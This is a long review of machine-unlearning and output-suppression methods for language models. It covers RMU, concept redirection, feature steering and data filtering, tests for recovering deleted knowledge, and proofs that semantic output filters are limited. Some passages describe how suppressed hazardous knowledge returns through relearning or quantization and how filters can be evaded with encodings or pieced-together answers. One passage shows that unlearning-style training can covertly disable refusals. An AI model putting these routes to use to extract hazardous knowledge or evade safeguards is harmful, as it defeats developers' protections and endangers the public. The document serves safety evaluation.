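With a general retain set, all three methods brought the model close to guessing on WMDP, with little loss of general knowledge. WMDP's questions are multiple choice, and on the ORT benchmark, gradient ascent and refusal tuning did much worse on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank ones. The benchmarks and models differ, but a plausible reason for the contrast is that if the hidden states for a question are mostly noise, the model can't produce the right answer as a word or as a letter.

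RMU still depends on the form of the question, because training has to teach the model which inputs to scramble. This is consistent with the finding that the model failed on "Challenger" but not on "challenger", and that RMU transfers weakly to other languages.

The training also doesn't seem to single out hazardous facts very precisely. When the retain set contained ordinary biology and security texts, RMU lowered the WMDP score by only 10 points instead of 26, and it lowered MMLU more. Harmless and hazardous texts share many words in these fields (about 28% in computer security). Part of RMU's success with a general retain set may therefore come from recognising the field and scrambling everything in it. SRMU reduces this problem but doesn't solve it.

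Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their own variants may be "superficial masking", which blocks the model's access to knowledge that its weights still contain.

### Redirecting one concept to another

Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), from Ye and colleagues, makes a model treat one concept as another. In their main example, the model processes the name "Stephen King" as if it referred to Donald Trump. ROCR relies on earlier findings that a model gathers what it has learned about a person at the last token of the name, and that feed-forward networks add much of it.

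A feed-forward network first computes a long list of activations and then multiplies it by a matrix D to get the vector that it adds to the hidden state. ROCR changes only D, in one early layer, in three steps:

1. Run five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model, record the activations at the last token of the name, and average them. Call the result k.
2. Average the hidden states for "Donald Trump" in the same way, and subtract the average hidden state for "Stephen King". The difference R is what the network has to add to turn King's hidden state into Trump's.
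3. Change D so that the activations k add R to the usual output, while the activations for ordinary text produce the same output as before.

For the third step, Ye and colleagues ran 100,000 Wikipedia entries through the model to find the directions that ordinary activations use. A matrix P removes these directions and keeps the rest. The new matrix is

D′ = D + RkᵀP(kkᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. This simplifies to

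D′ = D + RkᵀP / (1 + s), with s = kᵀPk.

The number s is the squared length of the part of k that lies outside the protected directions. If an activation list lies entirely within those directions, P turns it into zero and the edit leaves the output unchanged. For King's activations, the output moves by a fraction s/(1 + s) of R. The edit therefore works well only if a large part of King's activations lies outside the directions that ordinary text uses.

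One edit took 21 seconds, while training with DPO took up to 40 minutes. The table shows how much ROCR reduced the probability of the correct answers on ORT relative to the original model, with changes on the retain set in brackets.

| Format | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | −71% (−3%) | −59% (−7%) |
| Fill in the blank | −60% (−8%) | −45% (−6%) |
| Multiple choice | −25% (−3%) | −19% (−2%) |
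| Spelled out | −29% (−2%) | −22% (+3%) |

On Llama3, ROCR beat gradient ascent, NPO, refusal tuning and DPO in every format, and it hurt performance on the retain set less than any of them in nearly every format. This is good evidence that ROCR is more precisely targeted than the other four methods.

The evidence that ROCR's effect depends less on the format is much weaker. On Llama3, the drop for spelled-out answers was 40% as large as the drop for plain questions, compared with 34% for gradient ascent. The drop for multiple choice was 41% as large as the drop for fill-in-the-blank questions, the same as for gradient ascent. The two methods have almost identical ratios if we use log odds to correct for the different starting points. ROCR therefore suppresses more in every format but narrows the gaps between formats little, if at all. Mistral is a partial exception, since gradient ascent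 had reduced its multiple-choice answers by only 3%.

#### What the edited model writes

The example answers are better evidence that ROCR acts on something more general than tokens. The edited Llama3 named *The Art of the Deal*, Trump's 1987 book, as Stephen King's first published novel. It said King's family settled in Queens, New York City, when he was 11, and it changed his nickname from "King of Horror" to "King of Real Estates". Nobody had trained the model on these answers, which follow from one change to how it processes King's name.

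Well-known people were the best replacements, probably because the model has more facts to use in place of the original ones. Redirecting King to the video game Minecraft also worked, but less well, and the model called him a physicist in one answer. Random noise was a slightly less effective target than another person.

ROCR changes only the link between the name and the person, so the facts about King that other layers supply are presumably still there. The edit responds to the activations at the end of the name, so it might do nothing when someone refers to him as the author of *The Shining* or as Richard Bachman, his pen name. The example questions all use his name, so they don't test this. ROCR is also designed to produce false statements about real people, which may be worse than a refusal for a company handling a privacy request.

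### Steering away from forbidden words

A sparse autoencoder gives an engineer a list of features to edit. It approximates the hidden state as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector, each feature j has a fixed direction dⱼ, and its strength aⱼ is zero most of the time. An engineer can turn a feature off by subtracting aⱼdⱼ, or clamp it, which means holding its strength at a chosen value. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) proposes clamping as an alternative to RMU, partly because nobody can easily tell what RMU's training has changed in the weights.

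The Taboo experiment by Candussio and colleagues is a direct comparison between suppressing words at the output and steering away from them inside the model. It used the same 194 Italian cards for each method. For the steering, the researchers put each forbidden word into the Italian sentence for "The forbidden word is …" and ran it through Gemma-3-4b. At layer 29 of 34, they picked the feature that responded most strongly to the word, out of about 65,000. They averaged the directions of a card's features to get a vector d, and changed the hidden state at every step of the description to

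h′ = h + α‖h‖d.

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, and α is negative, so the state moves away from d. The prompt named the word to describe but not the forbidden words.

A description followed the rules if it contained neither the target word nor a forbidden word in any inflected form. To test how informative the descriptions were, the researchers had Gemma and GPT-OSS guess the target. The table shows how often the target's first token was among the guesser's ten most likely tokens.

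| Gemma's descriptions | Followed the rules | Gemma guessed | GPT-OSS guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Forbidden words listed in the prompt | 91.2% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Broad token ban | 98.5% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Ban with backtracking | 96.4% | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Steering | 55.7% | 21.1% | 5.7% |

Steering was by far the least reliable way to keep the forbidden words out. Gemma used a forbidden word verbatim in 31% of steered descriptions, down from 52% with no restriction.

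#### Did steering keep the associations?

Candussio and colleagues noticed that Gemma guessed better from steered descriptions than from those written under a token ban. They suggest that steering let the model keep the associations it needed for a good description, while the ban made the description worse. If they are right, steering made the words less likely without removing the concepts behind them.

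The guessing scores don't support this explanation very well. The gap between steering and the broad token ban is about seven cards out of 194, and GPT-OSS found the steered descriptions harder. People did too. They guessed 38% of the targets from descriptions written under a ban, 31% from steered ones and 23% from prompted ones. (The steering figure appears to rest on only 29 descriptions, and the other two include descriptions by GPT-OSS.)

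Another, simpler explanation for Gemma's score is possible. Many of the steered descriptions still contained forbidden words, which game designers forbid because they make the target easier to guess. The steered descriptions fell between those written under the bans and the unrestricted ones, both in how often they broke the rules and in how often Gemma guessed the target. Comparing only the descriptions that followed the rules would help separate the two explanations.

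Even a clear advantage in guessing would mainly show that the target concept had survived, and the steering wasn't aimed at that concept. How often the model expressed the forbidden concepts through synonyms or descriptions would be better evidence about them, but the researchers didn't measure this. The forbidden words that remained show that steering didn't remove the concepts, but they provide little evidence about whether stronger or better-aimed steering could.

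The method was also a weak version of representation editing. Gemma-3-4b is a small model, and layer 29 comes after most of its processing. Using one example sentence per word is a crude way to choose features, and a feature that responds to a word may have little influence on whether the model writes it.

As its equation shows, the steering resembles a mild logit bias on the whole vocabulary, like the vocabulary shift that Gehman and colleagues tried against toxic text. It pushes the hidden state in the same direction at every step, by an amount proportional to the state's size, however strongly the state represents the forbidden concept. The model rescales the final state before the output layer, so if we ignore the last few layers, the push changes a given token's logit by roughly the same amount at every step. We may therefore learn less from the experiment about editing concepts than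 the difference in method suggests.

### Side effects

The guessers' scores were low partly because some descriptions were nonsense. Gemma described "semolino" (semolina) as a small, hard bump on the skin when steered, and as a salty drop of liquid under a ban. Steering also made the model switch languages far more often. About 45% of the steered descriptions that people read switched out of Italian, mostly into English, French or Spanish, compared with about 6% under a ban. The researchers targeted a few words per card, but the edit also affected the choice of language.

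Side effects can also be deliberate. Dang and colleagues first reported in January 2026 that RMU-style training can give a model a new behaviour while it forgets. They replaced the random target with

t = h₀(x_f) + c·v,

where v is the direction of a concept such as refusing requests, and c sets the strength. The hidden states for hazardous texts then move along v instead of towards noise.

Training Llama-3-8B to add a refusal direction to its internal states for hazardous texts lowered its WMDP score from 58.7% to 31.8%, about as much as training with a random direction did. But the model also refused all the harmless everyday instructions in the test, up from 4%. Training the model to remove the refusal direction from those states instead cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 2%. Someone could therefore release a model and claim it has lost dangerous knowledge when the same training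 has also disabled its refusals.

Some of the induced effects are useful. Given only a country's name and the word "Label", Zephyr-7B gave the capital 25% of the time. After training with a direction for that task, it did so 69% of the time and still scored near chance on WMDP.

The forgetting requires training. When Dang and colleagues added the direction to the hidden states during text generation, without any training, the model's behaviour changed but it did not selectively forget the hazardous material.

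An ordinary random target is unlikely to induce a particular behaviour, because almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Zephyr's hidden states. Dang and colleagues' bound gives a probability of almost 99% that the cosine of the angle between a random vector and a given concept's direction is below 0.05 in absolute value. Random targets can still damage a model, though. After one run with such a target, Mistral-7B answered neither "positive" nor "negative" for 93% of the positive texts in a sentiment test, up from 0% before the training.

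The usual tests, WMDP and MMLU, can miss all this. The training that made Llama-3-8B refuse every harmless instruction lowered its MMLU score only from 63.8% to 62.5%. A developer who checked only these two tests would have thought the model had forgotten the hazardous material and kept nearly everything else.

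## Can suppressed knowledge still be found inside the model?

A model that gives no answer, or a wrong one, may still hold the fact. Researchers check for this in two ways. In reading tests, they look for the information in the model's hidden states while it processes a question. In relearning tests, they train the model a little more on related material and check whether it recovers facts that this training didn't contain.

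### Reading the hidden states

The simplest reading test is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model normally multiplies only its final hidden state by the output matrix W. The logit lens does the same with the hidden state hₗ after an earlier layer l:

pₗ = softmax(W hₗ).

This gives a list of token probabilities for every layer, as if the model had stopped there. Given "The capital of France is", a researcher could see " Paris" move up the ranking from layer to layer. The method works because all the layers add to the same hidden state, so an answer often builds up well before the last layer.

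The logit lens misses information that an early layer encodes in a form the output matrix can't decode. Researchers can train a probe to find it, but they then have to test the probe on new hidden states. It also helps to train the same kind of probe on a model that never learned the material, for comparison, because a probe with enough examples can learn the task itself.

### Deleted facts in the middle layers

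In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used the logit lens on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. They took 587 facts that GPT-J knew, each with a one-token answer. For each fact, they used ROME, an editing method that changes a single weight matrix, to make the model answer "dummy" instead.

A fact counted as recovered if the answer was among 20 candidates, because a thief can try several passwords, and a person who has asked for their work address to be deleted wouldn't want it to appear even on a short list. One test collected the most probable tokens at several layers. Another collected the tokens whose probability rose or fell most from one layer to the next, since a deleted answer often becomes likely in the middle layers and then unlikely again before the final layer.

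The second test found the answer for 38% of the facts, and for 18% with only one candidate. Rewording the question, without looking inside the model, recovered 29% with 20 candidates. In the worst case, with a different editing method and different questions, the logit lens found 89% of the answers. Some of these hits may be guesses, because 20 candidates can include many of the plausible answers when the answer is a country. Guessing is a weaker explanation for the 18%, which allowed only one candidate.

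Patil and colleagues then edited the model so that the logit lens would show nearly equal probabilities for all tokens in the middle layers as well. The logit lens's success rate fell from 38% to 2.4%, but rewording the question still recovered 28% of the facts. Failing to find a fact with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that it was deleted.

### Putting features back

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish suppression from deletion using sparse autoencoders. They tested only one image classifier design, ViT-B/16, so their numbers don't carry over directly to language models. They trained the classifier on two ten-class image datasets and made it forget birds in one and gas pumps in the other.

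In each case they picked the 20 or 40 features most closely tied to the forgotten class. Switching these features off in the original model lowered its accuracy on that class by more than 80 points and hardly affected the other classes. They then ran each picture through the original and the unlearned model, and replaced the strength u of each chosen feature in the unlearned model with

u + α(o − u),

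where o is the feature's strength in the original. If the remaining layers recognised the class again, they counted the unlearning as suppression. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten class for four of the 12 methods, using the best of three layers for the restoration.

| Method | Birds, unlearned | Birds, restored | Gas pumps, unlearned | Gas pumps, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on random labels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
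| Weakening selected weights (SSD) | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0% | 38.6% |
| Resetting layers (EU-K) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Retraining without the class | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 99.0% |

With eight of the 12 methods, performance on both classes recovered to above 80%. Jang and colleagues conclude that most unlearning methods suppress a class without removing its features.

The retrained model makes this hard to accept as it stands. It started from a checkpoint pretrained on a large picture collection and was then trained only on the nine remaining classes. Jang and colleagues argue that it kept bird features from the earlier training, which is plausible. But nobody had trained it to label any picture "bird" in this task, so the inserted features themselves probably account for much of the result. The researchers also set α to 10. A value of 1 would copy the original strength exactly, and 10 overshoots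 it by nine times the difference between the two models.

The zeros for EU-K are also ambiguous, because the reset layers may be unable to turn bird features into the right label even if earlier layers still compute those features. Sparse autoencoders are an imperfect tool here. Jang and colleagues cite research that used them to extract features even from models with random weights.

*Representational Inertia* (2026) describes a similar experiment with language models. Copying internal activations from the original model into one trained with RMU, the method that scrambles hidden states, brought back the forgotten knowledge. Because the original model may have supplied that knowledge, the paper also tests a direction computed from the RMU-trained model alone. Using that direction recovered part of the lost performance, which is better evidence that some of the knowledge had stayed.

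### Information the model doesn't use

As the HeadEdit experiment showed, a probe can find information in a hidden state even when that information hardly affects what the model writes. The information may also come from the prompt rather than from anything the model has learned. If a user types "Paris", the hidden states will contain the word whether or not the model has learned anything about the city.

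A probe can also miss knowledge that a model still has, because a fact can be stored in the weights without appearing in the hidden states for a particular question. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes do poorly on models trained with RMU, even though some prompts can still extract the hazardous knowledge. Those prompts may not trigger RMU's scrambling of the hidden states.

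### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger designed a relearning test that doesn't depend on finding the right prompt or the right layer. Their definition of removal uses the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the correct answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method, then U has removed the fact when

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

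where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights after unlearning should look no different from those of a model that had learned 1949. The definition only makes sense for facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so they estimate it:

1. Collect facts that reveal nothing about each other, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century.
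2. Make the model unlearn all of them.
3. Train it again on four fifths of the facts (628 questions).
4. Test it on the other fifth (157 questions).

Knowing the year of one event doesn't help anyone work out the year of another. So if the model's answers to the last 157 questions improve, the knowledge must already have been in the weights, and the training must have undone whatever was hiding it.

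The recovery rate is the model's accuracy on these questions, divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same training. Deeb and Roger tested Llama 3 8B with gradient ascent plus a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. They chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Guessing inflates this rate a little. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%. Counting only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, the recovery rate would be 79%.

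#### Invented facts are easier to remove

The results were different for the birth years of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model themselves. The recovery rate was still high with RMU, but below 35% with the other two methods. A model that had never seen these birth years answered at most 31.2% of the questions correctly after the same training. That would be a recovery rate of about a third if the original model knew nearly all the answers, so a rate below 35% is close to what a model with no knowledge of these facts would get.

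The test can detect taught facts that are still in the model. Deeb and Roger taught one model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays was 35% after unlearning and rose to 83% after training on other birthdays. The low rates in the main experiment therefore probably reflect real removal, at least in large part.

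TOFU and several of the multilingual studies test unlearning on invented people, whom the models learned about shortly before the unlearning. Deeb and Roger suspect that such late training changes a model only superficially and is easy to reverse. Good results on TOFU may therefore overstate how well the same method would remove something the model learned in its original training.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some of the facts might not uncover the rest.

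### Can unlearning be made irreversible?

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, on hazardous knowledge and found that retraining on unrelated data could restore almost all of the performance the models had before unlearning.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, looked for conditions that make forgetting last. They sort outcomes by whether the forgetting is reversible and whether it damages the rest of the model. The ideal is irreversible forgetting with no such damage. The table shows their results for Yi-6B, an open model, on a long series of requests to forget research abstracts and program code. WAGLE is a technique that changes only the most influential weights.

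| Unlearning, and data for relearning | Forget set: before, unlearned, relearned | Retain set: before, unlearned, relearned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, small steps; the forget set | 78.9%, 9.1%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 6.2%, 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, large steps; the forget set | 78.9%, 0.0%, 2.1% | 65.5%, 0.0%, 1.8% |
| Gradient ascent with WAGLE and a retain loss; part of the retain set | 78.9%, 37.8%, 46.9% | 65.5%, 55.9%, 58.3% |
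| Gradient ascent with WAGLE and a retain loss; unrelated data | 78.9%, 27.8%, 31.5% | 65.5%, 51.4%, 53.5% |

With small steps, the model appeared to lose nearly everything and then recovered fully. The recovery on the forget set proves little, because the researchers retrained the model on that material and may have taught it again. The retain set is more informative because the relearning data didn't include it. Accuracy there rose from 6% to 65%, so the model must have kept most of that ability. With large steps, the forgetting and the damage to everything else were both permanent.

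Changes inside the model gave some indication of whether it would recover after relearning. Before any relearning, Xu and colleagues measured how far the hidden states had moved from their original positions. The average distance was about 12 in the run that later recovered and 133 in the run that didn't. Accuracy was less useful for predicting recovery because it had collapsed in both runs.

The two WAGLE runs come closest to the ideal. Relearning with retain data recovered 22% of the lost accuracy on the forget set, and relearning with unrelated data recovered 7%. Similar runs on two other models had the same outcome. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The "seemingly" is needed because the relearning was milder than in the main experiments, where a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The model also lost 10 to 14 points on the material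 it should have kept. The result is encouraging, but a model that regains little accuracy from unrelated data may still regain more from forget-set data.

No other gradient-based method seems to have done clearly better. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveyed these methods up to mid-2026 and found none that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

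### Leaving the material out of training

If removal is this difficult, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove texts related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two words from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents. A less strict version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and restore those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

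A word list works much better on training data than on a model's output. A filter that discards a document for containing two listed words also removes the synonyms, descriptions and explanations in that document. A token ban on the same words would leave all of those available. However, the strict filter also discards harmless biology.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the kind of biological texts they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This is a harsher test than Deeb and Roger's, because the new data contains the missing knowledge. The models still substantially resisted learning it, whereas earlier safeguards added after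 training typically failed within a few hundred steps.

Training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts the hidden states for unwanted text. The same training had no effect on the filtered models, as we'd expect if they had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, applied a form of filtering to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it was about to publish. Moonshot had noticed that the model was getting steadily better at attacking software as training went on (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

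Moonshot also trained a version without the removal, allowing a rare direct comparison. On a test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The extra training therefore added about 57 points, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain.

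This isn't a fair test of filtering at its best, because Moonshot built the new model on top of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security. *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, filtered all of the training data. The tests also differ, since the biology questions are mostly about facts and the hacking test is about a skill.

### Rebuilding a concept from what remains

A model can express something it was never taught directly, or that training removed, by working it out from other knowledge. If an engineer removes the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the model can still infer it from knowing where the French president lives and where the parliament meets. To prevent this, the engineer would also have to remove enough of those supporting facts, which people want the model to keep.

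Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by choosing facts that can't be guessed, and they say that their test therefore doesn't suit skills. Programming can't be split into parts so that practicing some teaches nothing about the others. The same is true of hacking. Finding a flaw in a program requires understanding how programs work, and Moonshot deliberately kept the training that teaches this. That probably explains much of the 81%.

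The missing knowledge can also come from the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research papers of the kind they had filtered out of the training data. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract of the right paper. They retained enough general biology to use the abstract, and a model with a search tool could find such a text itself. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but none of the combinations of defenses withstood further training combined with a supplied text.

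This limits what a relearning test can show. A model that recovers an isolated date after training on other dates had that date all along, but a model that recovers a skill or a conclusion may have rebuilt it from other knowledge.

### The same tests on a token ban

A tester can easily show that a token ban fails these tests. The ban doesn't change the model's own logits, so reading the final hidden state with the logit lens gives the original scores.

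Suppressing tokens leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who can switch off the setting can recover the original model without relearning. In Deeb and Roger's notation, U(θ) = θ, and the weights contain as much information about the answer as before. Gradient ascent and RMU do change the weights, even if most of the information survives.

Making the ban permanent in the output layer changes little inside the model. Xu and colleagues point out that a small change near the logits can collapse a model's accuracy without changing its internal representations. If an engineer deletes the output row for "pot", the final hidden state for the soup sentence stays the same. Anyone with an older copy of the model can multiply that state by the old row to recover the old score, and anyone without one can train a probe for the same purpose.

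## What safety promises can each method support?

A token ban leaves a model's knowledge in place, which is a failing only if someone has promised to remove that knowledge. A company that promises never to print a certain slur can keep its word by checking the text before users see it. But if it tells a customer that it has erased their data, it is making a claim about the model's weights, which checking the text cannot support.

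The strength of a promise also depends on who might try to extract the content. Shankar and colleagues distinguish people who can only send prompts, people who also know something about how the developer built or altered the model, and people who hold its weights. They consider suppression enough, under ordinary conditions, against someone who wants a model to recite copyrighted text. For hazardous knowledge, they think the model must be equivalent to one retrained without the material.

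### Can a program check what a text means?

A string ban can come with a guarantee because a program can decide with certainty whether a text contains a given string. Companies that want to block a whole subject often use a classifier instead, usually a second language model that checks the content of the answer. A classifier can catch a paraphrase that a word list would miss, but *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, such a classifier can't be perfect.

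Their argument starts from a condition they call the invariance of semantic censorship. Let g be a reversible transformation of strings, such as a translation into a private code. If a text x is forbidden because of its meaning, then g(x) must also be forbidden if the recipient knows how to reverse g. This seems reasonable, since a dangerous instruction is no safer in code if the reader has the key.

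The theorem needs two assumptions. The model must be able to follow a user's instructions for transforming its output, and the user may know how to reverse a transformation that the filter knows nothing about. Let Σⁿ be the set of all strings of at most n tokens, and P the set of permitted ones. Then

P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ,

so the filter has to block everything or nothing.

The proof is short. Suppose that some string x is permitted and some string y is forbidden. There is a reversible transformation that swaps x and y and leaves every other string alone. Someone who sees only x can't tell whether the model meant x or meant y and applied the swap. If the user knows the swap, the invariance condition makes x forbidden, which contradicts the starting point. (Glukhov and colleagues use sets of strings, but one of each kind is enough.)

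#### How much the theorem rules out

The proof depends mostly on the invariance condition. It treats a text as forbidden if the text might encode something forbidden for some reader. By that standard even "yes" is suspect, because two people can agree that it stands for anything. The swap would also be useless to most users, since nobody can define it without already having y. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a real attacker would need a transformation that works without knowing the output. Encryption meets that requirement, so the problem isn't purely theoretical, but the theorem gives no estimate of how often such attempts succeed.

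The assumption that models can follow the instructions was doubtful in 2023, when they often made mistakes in this kind of task. Glukhov and colleagues expected tools for running code to solve this problem. Models have become far more capable since then, so the assumption is more realistic now.

The theorem applies only to filters that check the output alone. A filter that also reads the prompt might detect a request for a transformation, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't apply to such filters. But they argue that a prompt can contain a program, and by Rice's theorem no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program does. Rice's theorem assumes idealised computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, and antivirus software is useful despite facing much the same problem.

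They also describe a limit of string rules. A user can collect harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards, and a filter that checks one answer at a time won't detect this. Even a system with only two permitted answers could reveal one bit of information per question. But the user has to know how to combine the pieces, and someone who knows that may not need the model.

#### A later result

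Ball and Gluch (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some language models have no efficient prompt filter. Someone can easily construct harmful prompts for these models that are computationally indistinguishable from harmless ones, meaning that no program with a realistic running time can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. They also identify a natural setting in which filtering the output is computationally intractable.

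The difference between the prompts may be real, but finding it takes too much computation, whereas the obstacle in the 2023 theorem is that the output alone doesn't contain enough information to settle what it means to its reader. Ball and Gluch's result on prompts shows that there are models for which finding the difference is this hard, but not that every commercial model is one of them. They conclude that developers can't separate a system's intelligence from its judgment, so an external filter won't make an unsafe model safe. That may be right, but the evidence on unlearning suggests that changing the model itself is also difficult.

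#### Lowering the risk anyway

Classifiers are still worth using despite both results. Glukhov and colleagues themselves say that classifiers can make an attacker's work harder. They want companies to treat the problem as one of computer security, a field used to problems without complete solutions. Its usual methods include monitoring users and controlling access so that an untrusted person's text never reaches sensitive data or tools.

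*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) tested classifiers that check both prompts and answers. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated attack prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but required about 24% more computation. In a later public trial, four of 339 participants got past all eight levels of the challenge.

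The 4.4% is an average over prompts, but a determined attacker can keep trying prompts until one works, so the public trial is a better guide to what such a person can achieve. Most people in the trial failed and a few succeeded, so the protection is useful but doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail.

### The guarantees side by side

In the table below, an ordinary user asks a question plainly or rewords it once or twice. A determined user searches systematically for a prompt that works. A holder of the weights can run, change and retrain the model.

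| Method | What a developer can prove | What researchers have only measured | Who could still reach the content | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ban | The listed tokens never appear, if the provider really applies a hard ban | With its preferred tokens blocked, a large Qwen model still solved 93% of the mathematics problems it had solved before | Ordinary users, through other spellings and synonyms; holders of the weights, by switching the ban off | Every other use of the token, including longer words built from it |
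| String ban | The listed strings never appear in the text it checks | MemFree cut literal copying by 94% but left the copying of plots and characters about as common | Ordinary users, through paraphrase; holders of the weights, by leaving the check out | Legitimate uses of the string; speed, if the list is long |
| Meaning-based output classifier | Nothing general about meaning | Together with a prompt classifier, it cut successful attack prompts from 86% to 4.4% | Determined users; holders of the weights, by leaving the classifier out | Harmless answers that it blocks by mistake; computing cost |
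| Unlearning | Equivalence to retraining, but for none of the large-model methods that Shankar and colleagues reviewed | JensUn++ cut the share of facts revealed from 95% to 3%; with three other methods, relearning restored at least 88% of the accuracy on facts from original training | Sometimes ordinary users, in another wording or language; determined users; holders of the weights, by further training | Related facts, and sometimes general skill |
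| Representation editing | With LEACE, linear readers can only guess, on the data used to compute the edit | RMU cut a hazardous-knowledge score from 54.7% to 28.4%, where guessing gives 25% | Users whose wording doesn't trigger the edit; holders of the weights, by further training or by removing the edit | Harmless knowledge in the same field |
| Filtered training data | No training document breaks the filter's rule | The models in *Deep Ignorance* scored near chance on hazardous biology and resisted 300 million tokens of retraining | Anyone who can put the missing text in the prompt; holders of the weights with enough data | Harmless knowledge in the discarded documents |

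The most reliable guarantees are about strings. Filtering training data can provide one, because a program can completely check a string rule such as "discard every document with two listed words." But following the rule doesn't prove that the model can't work something out from the remaining documents.

A proof for unlearning would be worth a great deal more. Yoon and colleagues give a common version, which researchers borrowed from differential privacy. Let X be the model after unlearning and Y the retrained reference. For every set S of possible results,

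Pr[X in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y in S] + δ,

and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than about 11% likelier with one model than with the other. The promise covers every test that anyone could run, including tests on the weights. A developer who actually retrains meets it with ε = δ = 0, at the full cost of training.

Without such a proof, unlearning can fail even when nobody attacks the model. Yoon and colleagues cite research in which quantization, a routine way of storing weights with fewer digits to save memory, restored information that unlearning had seemed to remove. A company that publishes an unlearned model can't control how others compress it.

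### When ChatGPT stopped at a name

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". A few other names had the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as guilty in a bribery case he had helped expose. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and lifted that block.

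From the outside, this looked like a string ban that ends the answer when it finds a match. It kept the names out, but it affected everybody called David Mayer, and a user who asked about the mayor without naming him might still have got the false story. Nothing about the block suggests that OpenAI had changed what the model had learned about any of these people.

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has made this objection in formal complaints. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block it, which would also have blocked other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT mixed true details about him, such as his home town, with an invented story that he had murdered two of his children. By then, ChatGPT could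 search the web and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that a company can't hide false information from users while it continues to process it internally.

EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand corrections and, in many cases, erasure. Whether these rights apply to a model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data.

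#### What the regulators have said

Regulators disagree about whether a language model stores personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that the model itself does not. On that view, people can exercise their rights over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model, so blocking a name could largely satisfy a complaint.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was more cautious in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting people's data directly from it and the likelihood of obtaining that data through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Regulators must decide case by case, considering all the means that somebody is reasonably likely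 to use.

A token or string ban can help only with queries, and only to the extent that it also stops paraphrases. It doesn't prevent direct extraction, which matters most when a company publishes its weights. The Board lists output filters among the measures that can reduce harm to individuals, but reducing harm is different from erasing data, and noyb's objection seems right on that point.

#### Could another method do better?

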